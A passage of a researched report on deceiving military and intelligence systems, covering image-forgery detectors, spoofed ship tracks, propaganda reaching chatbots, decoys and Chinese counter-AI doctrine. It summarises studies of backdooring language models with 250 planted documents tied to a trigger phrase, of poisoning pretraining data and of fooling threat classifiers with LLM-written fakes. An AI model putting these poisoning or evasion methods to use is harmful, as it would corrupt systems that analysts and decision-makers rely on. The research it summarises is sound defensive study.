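A forensic detector is a model trained to tell generated or altered pictures from real ones, often by patterns too faint for a person to see. Yerzhanuly trained and tested two kinds on satellite pictures from a collection of about 138,000. A vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture, was right 95.11 per cent of the time. A convolutional network, which focuses on local detail, was right 87.02 per cent of the time and sometimes misclassified real pictures of deserts and cloudy seas as fake.

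The fakes in those tests came mainly from the same two GANs as the fakes in the training data, so the scores measure how well the detectors spot fakes from generators they were trained on. This can be easy. In an experiment in *TerraDiT* (2026), a tiny network trained on pictures from one generator, SDXL, scored between 93 and 99 out of 100 at spotting other SDXL pictures.

An opponent may well use a generator whose images the detector was not trained on. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, built a collection of 18,410 overhead images to test detectors under such conditions. They took real pictures from six existing collections and made fakes with eight recent generators. They also altered real pictures by inpainting and by pasting in parts of the same picture or another one. Some tests use real pictures from unfamiliar sources, some use fakes from unfamiliar generators, and some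 use both.

In a comparison of five detectors, those trained on older image collections did much worse on the new GDD collection, even though one of the older collections contains a million fakes. Many older collections take their fakes from one type of generator and their real pictures from one source, so a detector can score well by learning the quirks of the collection. Detectors trained on GDD, which is smaller but more varied, performed best on pictures from outside their training collection.

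Results for everyday pictures are more encouraging. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports average accuracy of up to 98.2 and 94.6 per cent on two standard collections, using a method designed for unfamiliar generators. But in November 2026, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues still described detectors as usually unreliable on generators outside their training data, in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*. They improved detection by 12.6 per cent on average by filtering out the noise patterns specific to each source before training.

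*SimLBR* (2026) describes a detector that focuses on learning what real pictures look like, so that it might catch fakes from generators that don't exist yet. This seems sensible, but a high score on current generators can't show how well the detector will do on future ones. An opponent may also be able to test a fake on public detectors before using it.

Even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an agency buys 100,000 images, of which 100 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both real and fake images. It will flag 95 of the fakes and 4,995 real images, so only about one alarm in 54 will be correct. Yerzhanuly cites an earlier detector that scored 99.5 per cent on the same collections. At that accuracy, about one alarm in six would be correct.

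Fakes are probably much more common among dramatic wartime satellite pictures on social media than among purchased ones. If half of the social media pictures were fake, 95 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be correct. A detector is therefore more useful for sorting pictures found online than for searching purchased ones, where an alarm is mainly a reason to check the picture again. DW used a detector on an online picture of burning Qatari oil fields. The tool gave a 73 per cent chance that the picture was AI-generated, but DW warned about false alarms and relied mainly on a visible Gemini watermark in the corner.

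### What a signature from the satellite can prove

The alternative to searching for signs of forgery is to prove where a picture came from. A satellite operator can do this with a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. From satellite to user, it would work as follows:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key in protected hardware, ideally on the satellite, and publishes the other. A trusted organisation certifies that the public key belongs to the operator.
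2. When the satellite takes a picture, its software computes a hash, a short number that works like a fingerprint of the file. The hash covers the picture and details such as the time and the satellite's position, and changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
3. The software uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which travels with the picture.
4. On the ground, the operator corrects the colours, aligns the picture with a map and perhaps crops it. These changes alter the hash, so the operator's software signs the new version too, with a record of each change and a link to the original.
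5. The user's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the picture or its recorded time since the last signature, the check fails.

C2PA, a technical standard for photographs and other media, uses signed records. A successful check shows that someone with the operator's private key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. This holds only while the mathematics behind the signature is sound and nobody has stolen the key.

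Signatures would make Meier's supply-chain attack much harder, because an intruder who replaced a picture on its way to the buyer could not sign the replacement. But if the operator signs pictures only at its ground station, an intruder who gets in before that point can have a fake signed as genuine. Signing on the satellite prevents this for the original picture. The buyer still has to trust any later processing, or ask for the original and compare it with the processed version.

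A signature also can't show that the operator is honest. According to DW, Russia faked satellite imagery connected with the Malaysian airliner shot down in 2014. A state that controls a satellite company could sign a fake with the company's valid key. If the scene is staged, even an honest operator will put a valid signature on a picture of dummy tanks.

A missing digital signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Older pictures don't have one, and a screenshot of a signed picture doesn't keep the signature. If most genuine pictures online are unsigned, a model that rejected all unsigned material would discard a lot of true information.

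### Ordering an image instead of finding one

A buyer who orders a picture from a satellite operator chooses the place and time, knows which company took it, and can ask for the original file, with details such as the camera angle and time of capture. When a picture is found online, a stranger has chosen what to show. The stranger may have cropped or compressed the picture, written a false caption, or picked the one picture out of fifty that supports a particular story.

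The picture of the Bholari hangar on X was a dramatic close-up with invented detail, while Maxar's picture had a known date and showed partial damage from further away. After an attack on the airport at Niamey in Niger, pictures online appeared to show the passenger terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to help confirm that the online pictures were fake.

A picture found online can still help an agency decide where to look. The agency can then order a new satellite image of the place, which a forger on social media cannot alter. This costs money and takes time, since a satellite has to pass over and an ordinary camera needs a clear sky. During a blackout like the one Planet Labs imposed, a buyer may not get the new image at all. A commander who needs an answer within the hour may have only the online picture.

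Ordering also doesn't help much against a staged scene, because even amateurs track satellites and can calculate when one will pass.

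## Fabricated communications, reports and position signals

A ship's position report or an eyewitness's post contains only what the sender put into it, so someone can fake one without generating an image or building dummy tanks for a satellite to photograph. Analysts can check some of these messages against physical evidence, for example by looking for the ship in a satellite picture. Many written claims are harder to check, because nobody else was there or every other account repeats the original one.

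### Ships that were not there

Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the messages, and companies sell the combined data. An ordinary AIS message carries no digital signature, so a receiver can't verify that it came from the ship it names.

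Some false positions are accidents. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch, a group that monitors activity at sea, told Euronews (2021) that certain AIS units constantly shift or flip their coordinates, which makes ships appear to be in the Himalayas or over Antarctica. A ship can also receive manipulated GPS signals and transmit a wrong position without its crew knowing. In other cases, somebody adds a wholly simulated track to the data without any ship transmitting. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bergman gives the harmless example of imaginary yachts from simulated sailing races, which appeared alongside real traffic on public tracking sites, hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic.

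The false warships Bergman found in 2021 looked far more deliberate. That February, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman noticed a pattern in these messages that genuine ones lacked, and searched a global database for it. He found it in parts of the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

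He then looked for the ships in free images from Sentinel-2 and from Sentinel-1, whose radar works through cloud. He found images covering the reported place and time for 15 vessels from seven countries, and none of them showed the ship. When the same vessels sent normal messages, the images showed them at their reported positions. One false track put the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships about 20 miles off Ireland. None of the six was there, and press photographs showed them in port elsewhere.

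Nobody has established who made the tracks or how they got into the data. Several showed NATO or allied warships entering Russian waters, though some showed Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it still in Odesa. A few days later, Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. A model that treated the earlier track as real would have recorded an incursion that never happened, but learning to dismiss such tracks might have led it to dismiss the real passage as well.

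Bergman could expose the tracks because the forger had left a pattern in them and because warships are large enough to show up in free satellite images. A more careful forger might not leave a pattern. Most of the nearly one hundred suspected tracks also had no suitable satellite image, so only 15 were confirmed. One track, for example, showed the American destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters, but so briefly that no satellite image was available to check it.

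More recent cases mostly involve hiding a ship's real location. Since Western countries imposed sanctions on Russian oil, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear owners has carried it to Asia. Global Fishing Watch and its partner SkyTruth found that some operators broadcast false positions while their ships were hundreds of miles away. The tanker is real and its AIS unit is working, so the data has no suspicious gap. An analyst has to find the ship in an image of some other place, which is much harder than noticing that a patch of sea is empty.

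### Aircraft positions and radio traffic

Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system called ADS-B, whose ordinary messages are also unsigned. Receiver networks have a partial defence, because small differences in when several receivers hear the same message show roughly where the transmitter was. A simulated flight that somebody adds to the data without transmitting anything would fail this check. But someone who sees only the finished map can't run the check and has to trust whoever compiled it. Military aircraft can also fly without broadcasting, so an empty map is weak evidence that nothing is in the air.

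Sham radio traffic is much older, as Fortitude showed. A language model could now write the scripts and a voice generator could read them, which would save a good deal of work. But a listening service can often also measure where a signal comes from and how busy each transmitter is. Armies encrypt much of their traffic, which may leave an eavesdropper with only the pattern of transmissions. Generated speech doesn't put transmitters in the right places. It probably helps the deceiver most when the target's model is given only transcripts, because they omit the direction and strength of the signal.

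### Invented news, people and voices

False text is often attributed to a source that did not write it. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and included AI-generated audio in which Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, seemed to compare Moldovans to a flock of sheep. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked chatbots about the remark, and six of them repeated it as fact. They had probably processed written accounts of the recording rather than the audio. A tool that detects synthetic voices would not have helped, because a written account of a fake recording looks the same as an account of a real one.

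Deceivers can also invent whole institutions. *OpenAI выявила российскую ботоферму, использовавшую ChatGPT*, a Russian-language news report, describes apparently Russian ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI blocked. Their operators promoted the "International Burke Institute", which posed as an Israeli think tank and claimed to work with well-known scholars. They used ChatGPT to write comments under other people's posts, and to make logos and profiles for dozens of Telegram channels aimed at readers in the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. An invented institute with a website, publications and people who discuss them is more convincing than an invented eyewitness with one post, both to a reader and to a model that rates a source by how often others mention it.

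The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots treat one such source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and is under EU and US sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French. In 52 per cent of answers the models rejected or debunked the claims, in 16.6 per cent they endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, and in 30.9 per cent they discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

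The claims were lurid, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, so it is worrying that any model treated them as plausible. But some of the models were old or small. OpenAI said it had already retired the model Demos tested, and Mistral said its finished product had safeguards that the raw model lacked.

It can be hard to show that a particular fake caused a false answer. In March 2026, doctored videos showed two foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026). The chatbots confidently said yes in 11 of 24 answers. One named a different musician, Serj Tankian, but the journalists found no such criticism by him.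 The videos may have influenced these answers, but the chatbots could also have guessed, since musicians often criticise politicians.

### An experiment on threat intelligence

Much like military analysts, cybersecurity teams have more material than they can read, so they use software to do the first sort of public posts when looking for early signs of an attack. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) tested whether text written to deceive could get past that software.

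The researchers began with 31,281 Twitter posts, 11,074 of which concerned security. A language model rewrote each security post so that it still looked like a warning but described something harmless. One example announces a software upgrade with a "performance rating" of 10/10, written in the format that specialists use to rate the severity of a flaw. Three people with experience in threat intelligence removed 1,340 texts that didn't look like security messages, which left 9,734.

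The researchers then had several models decide whether each text was about security. The correct answer was always no. The false positive rate, the share of these texts that a model wrongly judged to be about security, was 97 per cent for a specialised classifier (a small model trained for this one task) and 75 per cent for ChatGPT-4o, even though it had also written fakes for the experiment.

These rates are for texts designed to fool the software, so they are a poor guide to how often it misjudges ordinary posts. The researchers had refined their instructions over five rounds, checking the results against the specialised classifier each time. Before the refinement, the rates were 87 per cent for that classifier and 51 per cent for ChatGPT-4o. The language model's advantage may have arisen partly because nobody was adjusting the fakes to fool it specifically.

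For military assessment, the experiment's main limit is that it tested whether a model can recognise a topic, not whether it can recognise a lie. If someone posts a false report that 40 tanks have crossed a bridge, a classifier that labels the post "troop movements" is correct, and some later step has to find out whether the tanks exist. The 97 per cent figure suggests that a filter which relies on vocabulary and format offers almost no protection against someone who imitates both, so later steps would have to catch nearly all such reports. It doesn't mean that a military system would accept 97 per cent of false reports.

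ChatGPT-5-mini, the newest model in the experiment, did somewhat better than ChatGPT-4o, accepting 68 per cent of the texts against 75 per cent. On extracts from professional threat reports it accepted 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 97 per cent for the specialised classifier. The overall improvement matters little in practice when text costs so little to generate. To get 100 fakes through, an opponent would need about 133 attempts against ChatGPT-4o and about 147 against ChatGPT-5-mini. But ChatGPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and the much stronger models of 2026 might well recognise that an "upgrade" is not an attack.

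An opponent can also hide genuine information among many paraphrases of it, without writing about anything false. Shafee and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every genuine security post ten times, and the specialised classifier accepted 88 per cent of the 110,740 results. Each one was on the right topic, but together they would have overwhelmed the people who read the alerts. The researchers point out that fact-checking is a poor defence because the paraphrases stay plausible. Grouping near-identical messages would presumably help more.

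### Verification gets less attention than collection

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and sorted them by stage of work. Researchers had covered collection and analysis well but had done much less on verification, reporting, dissemination and decision support. The survey groups these four stages together as underexplored without ranking verification below the others, but verification matters most against a deceiver.

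More than twenty of the studies named hallucination, where a model generates false information, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system, finding 4 per cent under favourable conditions. Researchers had tested AI agents, which choose their own tools and carry out several steps, only when nobody was trying to deceive them. This is a serious gap, because an agent chooses what to read next and could follow a false lead through several planted pages.

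The survey also shows how much a score depends on the test. ChatGPT-4o got 91 per cent on a multiple-choice cybersecurity exam, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. In another test, based on the daily work of threat analysts, no model's reports or descriptions of complex attackers met the analysts' standards. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help with collection and initial sorting while people keep responsibility for verification. This is sensible, but the threat-intelligence experiment targeted the sorting step, and people cannot verify material that a model has already screened out.

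### False text in the training data

In most of the cases so far, a model could have read the false item while preparing its answer, as a chatbot with web search does. Data poisoning is harder to undo because deleting the item doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it.

Shafee and colleagues simulated what happens when owners retrain a model on material that it has already processed. They added 9,402 accepted fakes to the specialised classifier's training data over seven rounds. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of real threats a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.93 after the first 500 fakes, 0.90 after 4,500 and 0.57 at the end, when nearly half of the training examples labelled as security-related were fakes. The damage was severe, but it took thousands of fakes,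 and human reviewers had to approve them. A few missed fakes would probably not ruin the kind of warning model that Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed, which staff retrain overnight.

Large language models learn from far more text, much of it from the public web, but a few planted documents can still affect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The planted documents taught them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

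The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest models, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

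The result is important because it means that a model's size alone does not protect it. But making a model produce gibberish is very different from military deception. Gibberish is easy to notice, and an analyst who sees it loses a tool without believing anything false. The team did not test whether 250 documents could plant a believable falsehood, such as the wrong location for a brigade, or whether the fault would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards.

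In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on web text that included planted passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. When planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the preference rose by about 20 percentage points in the two largest models, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing an assistant, only 1 to 3 points of the increase remained in the larger models, while the smallest model kept about 7 of its 19 points.

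The smallest amount of planted text in that experiment was 0.001 per cent of the training data, or roughly 520,000 tokens for the largest model. This is slightly more than in the 250 documents that produced gibberish. It raised the preference by 11 points before the instruction training and by about 2 points after it. A small amount of planted text can therefore cause a crude fault such as gibberish, yet have little effect on the views a finished model expresses. But all of these models are tiny compared with those in use in 2026, and the web is full of genuine text about Boeing. There would be much less genuine text to offset planted claims about an obscure military unit.

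Graf and colleagues also checked whether planted text would get through the filters that developers use to clean web data. The filters removed about 94 per cent of the pages that carried it, but also about 93 per cent of comparable ordinary pages. They were discarding low-quality pages in general, and the planted text made little difference.

### Does the Pravda network shape what chatbots say?

The best-known suspected large-scale attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots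 more than at people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The most quoted evidence came from NewsGuard a month later, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) was first to report it. In NewsGuard's tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, then reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that it had found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources, in the notes that X users add to misleading posts, and in chatbot answers. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it in a web search, so these findings are good evidence that chatbots read the network's articles but weak evidence that they learned from them in training.

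DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks at training data directly. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word, so models can memorize propaganda from the open web.

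That article did not come from Pravda, though. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its material, so DFRLab could not properly test whether a model had learned from it. The group also tried and failed to make the model reproduce text from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Text in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single monthly release of about two billion pages, they would be one page in 50,000.

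DFRLab expects the network's pages to "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russia, and cites the 250-document experiment as evidence. It says the experiment shows that a few documents can compromise a model's answers, which is a stronger claim than the gibberish result justifies. It also says that only complete retraining can fix a poisoned model. That seems too strong as well, since clean training weakened the effect in one experiment and instruction training removed most of it in another.

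*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study published in October 2025, makes the most direct case against the grooming theory. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only 1 per cent used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Nearly all the references came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, rather than questions about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were running into data voids, subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing.

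They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own study was small, used only English, and took place on a single day in April 2025.

Later tests still disagree. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026, although these claims came from many sources. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) used 30 questions, written by NPR and NewsGuard's researchers, about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automated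 such tests on a large scale and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and question it more than half the time when they do present it. They attribute the earlier high figures mainly to small samples.

The network probably has little influence on chatbot answers to general questions, and nobody has shown that it has changed a leading model through training. The choice of test questions seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. The reassuring results apply least to military work, because an intelligence analyst seldom asks whether a famous rumour is true. She is more likely to ask what crossed a particular bridge last night, which falls into a data void where the only public answer may be the one the opponent posted.

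*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may seek out data voids to influence chatbots. A Lawfare article describes how invented stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up and repeat them. By then the same claim appears on many sites, an example of circular reporting.

Developers can block known propaganda sites when a model searches the web, and can remove their pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, out of its training data. They believed that nobody had done this for a language model before. This precaution takes little effort, but it only works on sites that somebody has already identified, and the same text can reappear on a new site the next day.

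## Staged military activity, decoys and patterns that fool classifiers

An opponent can deceive an intelligence system by changing the scene itself and letting the sensor record it correctly. An investigator can look for a fault in a forged picture or a false ship track, or compare it with a better source. But if a satellite photographs an inflatable tank, the picture is authentic and its digital signature is valid. A forensic detector will find nothing wrong with the file, and a second picture from another company will show the same object. The mistake comes later, when a program labels the object "tank" or an analyst concludes that a brigade has arrived.

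A decoy is a real object or transmitter that imitates a military asset to deceive an opponent's sensors, like the dummy landing craft of Operation Fortitude. Staged activity disguises behaviour, as when an army presents its preparations for war as an exercise. Both can fool people as well as machines. An adversarial pattern is a marking computed to make a model misclassify a picture, though a person looking at the same picture may notice only an odd sticker.

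### The sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From 1968 to 1972 the US Air Force tried to stop North Vietnam from sending trucks down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos. To find the trucks, it used Igloo White, a system of sensors and computers that was a forerunner of today's assessment models.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive. Most were microphones, which hung in the trees or stuck in the ground, or seismic sensors, which detected tremors. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. There, two IBM computers, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to a map of the trail. Analysts could then estimate a convoy's speed and direction,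 and strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

Wind, thunder, rain and frogs all set off the seismic sensors, so analysts had to deal with false alarms even without enemy deception. The North Vietnamese added to the problem by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to mislead the chemical sensors that detected sweat and urine. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, cites a North Vietnamese general who believed that his side could recognise aircraft dropping sensors, because they dived at a shallower angle than bombers and the objects seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers who knew roughly where the sensors lay could smash them or go around them. Nalty writes that they could also fool the sensors, "perhaps" with only recorded truck noise.

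*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) calls the Air Force's truck-detecting sensor system "at best, mildly successful, and easily spoofed". The reported tricks are plausible, but the evidence for them is anecdotal, and without a count of the false convoys that analysts accepted, it is hard to know how easy the spoofing was. A loudspeaker playing truck sounds wouldn't shake the ground as a truck does, and from late 1968 the Air Force had a sensor that combined a microphone with a tremor detector. In 1971 it tested 44 devices that picked up the electrical signals of petrol engines. They agreed with the other sensors about 80 per cent of the time, though lightning could set them off.

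Mistakes were also hard to discover afterwards, and the evidence for this is better. Over four dry seasons the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. In the 1969–70 season it sent aircraft at dawn to photograph stretches of road where crews had reported hits. In the first six weeks the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills, but the Air Force did not lower its total. The other 96 reports may still have been true, because the North Vietnamese hid wrecks in the jungle and some crews may have given the wrong position.

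The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would reduce 46,000 trucks to 11,500. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, so they may not have been as inflated as critics thought. But Nalty points out that North Vietnam may have ordered many of those trucks for its planned 1972 offensive rather than to replace losses. At night, it could be hard to tell from the air whether a bomb had hit a truck or an empty road, and the Air Force general in charge of operations doubted that anyone could prove that one programme of sensor-guided night attacks had "killed a single truck".

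The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, and running the system cost about another $200 million a year. Its sensors also missed real targets, including North Vietnamese tanks that came all the way down the trail into South Vietnam in 1972.

### Exercises that make preparations look routine

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) recounts how the Egyptian military, before it attacked Israel in October 1973, convinced the Israelis that its preparations were only large routine exercises. Egypt did not need decoys for this. The soldiers and vehicles were real, and although Egypt could not have hidden them all, it concealed their purpose.

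Repetition strengthens this kind of deception because it lowers the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, seeing massed vehicles raised the chance of an attack from 5 to 51 per cent. Suppose the neighbour now holds so many exercises that vehicles mass 40 per cent of the time when no attack is coming, instead of 4 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and seeing massed vehicles raises the chance of an attack from 5 to just under 10 per cent.

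A model could give this answer without miscalculating, because it could have learned the 40 per cent from an accurate record of real exercises, all of which ended with the troops going home. But the opponent produced that record and can decide when to break the pattern. As Simpson warned, a system that keeps learning could come to treat abnormal activity as normal. Retraining the model more often would only make it learn the pattern sooner. The defender needs signs that an exercise would not produce, such as preparations too costly to make for show.

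Exercises are expensive, but unlike dummy tanks, they also train the army that holds them, so they are still useful if the deception fails.

Ukraine did something similar in 2024, using a defensive deployment rather than an exercise as cover. It moved many troops into its Sumy region, ostensibly to defend against a Russian incursion, then used them to invade Russia's neighbouring Kursk region. Ryan and Singer add that Ukraine had encouraged both the Russians and its own allies to believe that it could not mount a large offensive. This is another example of Magruder's principle, because the Russians only had to keep believing what they already believed. A vision model could have counted every vehicle in Sumy correctly, but the count would not have shown whether they were there to defend or attack.

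### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night, according to Ryan and Singer, to overwhelm air defences and confuse commanders about the real targets. This is an ambiguity-increasing deception, and it can work even if the defenders know that many of the drones are decoys. Suppose 60 decoys and 40 armed drones arrive, and a classifier labels 90 per cent of each kind correctly. If the defenders fire only at the drones it labels as armed, they fire at 36 armed drones and six decoys, and ignore four armed drones. If they fire at all 100, they waste 60 shots on decoys.

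Reliable totals for either side's decoys are harder to get, because armies want to hide how many they have and which ones worked, and have little reason to admit firing at the enemy's.

Sound decoys have also returned. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines. The speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of armed ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked where the Russians did not expect them and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. An all-robot attack would probably have surprised the Russians anyway, so it is unclear how much the speakers contributed.

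A voice recording imitates only one of the signs by which an army can recognise a unit. Vehicles and headquarters also have a visible shape, give off heat and send out radio signals. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) explains why a decoy usually has to imitate more than one of these. Dolan is a US Army captain at the National Training Center in California, where one regiment plays the enemy. That regiment locates a command post from its radio emissions, sends a drone to confirm the target, and then passes the target to the artillery. A decoy command post therefore has to fool both the radio search and the drone. If it does, the enemy wastes shells and reveals the position of its guns, which the other side can then attack.

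Dolan, who knows how the opposing force works, calls such countermeasures "unexercised", so the article is a proposal, not a report of a trial. Ryan and Singer expect 3D printing to make decoys cheaper, because a unit could print dummy equipment and large numbers of false transmitters near the front. This seems likely for simple shapes and small transmitters, but imitating a working headquarters for several kinds of sensor at once would remain harder.

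### The exercise at Zhurihe

In a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, Chinese forces did what Dolan proposes, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (November 2025). The Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery in waves and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

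The Red commander placed decoy guns around the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real, and Blue gave away its positions by firing. This was a misleading deception because Blue was confident enough in one wrong conclusion to commit its artillery.

The Zhurihe exercise is good evidence that the Chinese army trains against AI-assisted targeting, but weaker evidence of how well decoys would work against it in a war. Controllers decided each side's losses, and the explanation for the result comes from the winning commander. The account includes neither the number of decoys nor a description of Blue's AI, so the decoys might have fooled human analysts just as easily. A better test would give the same sensor data to people with and without the AI and compare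 how many decoys each group attacked.

### The Chinese "counter-AI" scheme

Chinese military writers treat the enemy's AI as a target in its own right. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued in May 2025 that the most reliable way to defeat it is to attack data, algorithms and computing power at the same time:

- Attacks on data feed false or useless material into the enemy's system, or corrupt the examples from which its models learn. They also include coatings and transmitters that make one vehicle resemble another to radar, cameras and heat sensors. Some even imitate engine vibration.
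- Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in a model with specially crafted inputs. They may interfere with the "reward" signals that tell a learning system how well it is doing, or send it on fruitless searches.
- Attacks on computing power can be physical or cyber strikes on data centres and communication links. They can also flood the area with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's computers waste time processing it.

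Only part of this scheme is deception. A missile strike on a data centre is not deceptive, and jamming may only leave the enemy without information. But the parts can support each other. A system short of computing power may have to skip a second check that would have exposed a decoy, and an operator who has lost one sensor may rely too much on another that has been fooled.

In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, which pilots had to tell apart. A 2024 Chinese study examined how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Both examples are about seeing through deception, which suggests that China expects to face it too.

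Chinese companies sell equipment for deceiving sensors. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts that an operator controls remotely. Others sell camouflage meant to hide equipment from several kinds of sensor, and devices that generate false radar targets. Advertisements are poor evidence that these products would fool a current model, but they do show that the sellers expect to find buyers.

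PLA Daily also warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice. Defense One similarly recommends that American forces put false targets into every major exercise. This seems sensible, and it would also produce records, now scarce, of how often people and models mistake decoys for real targets when someone is trying to deceive them.

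### How a computed pattern fools a model

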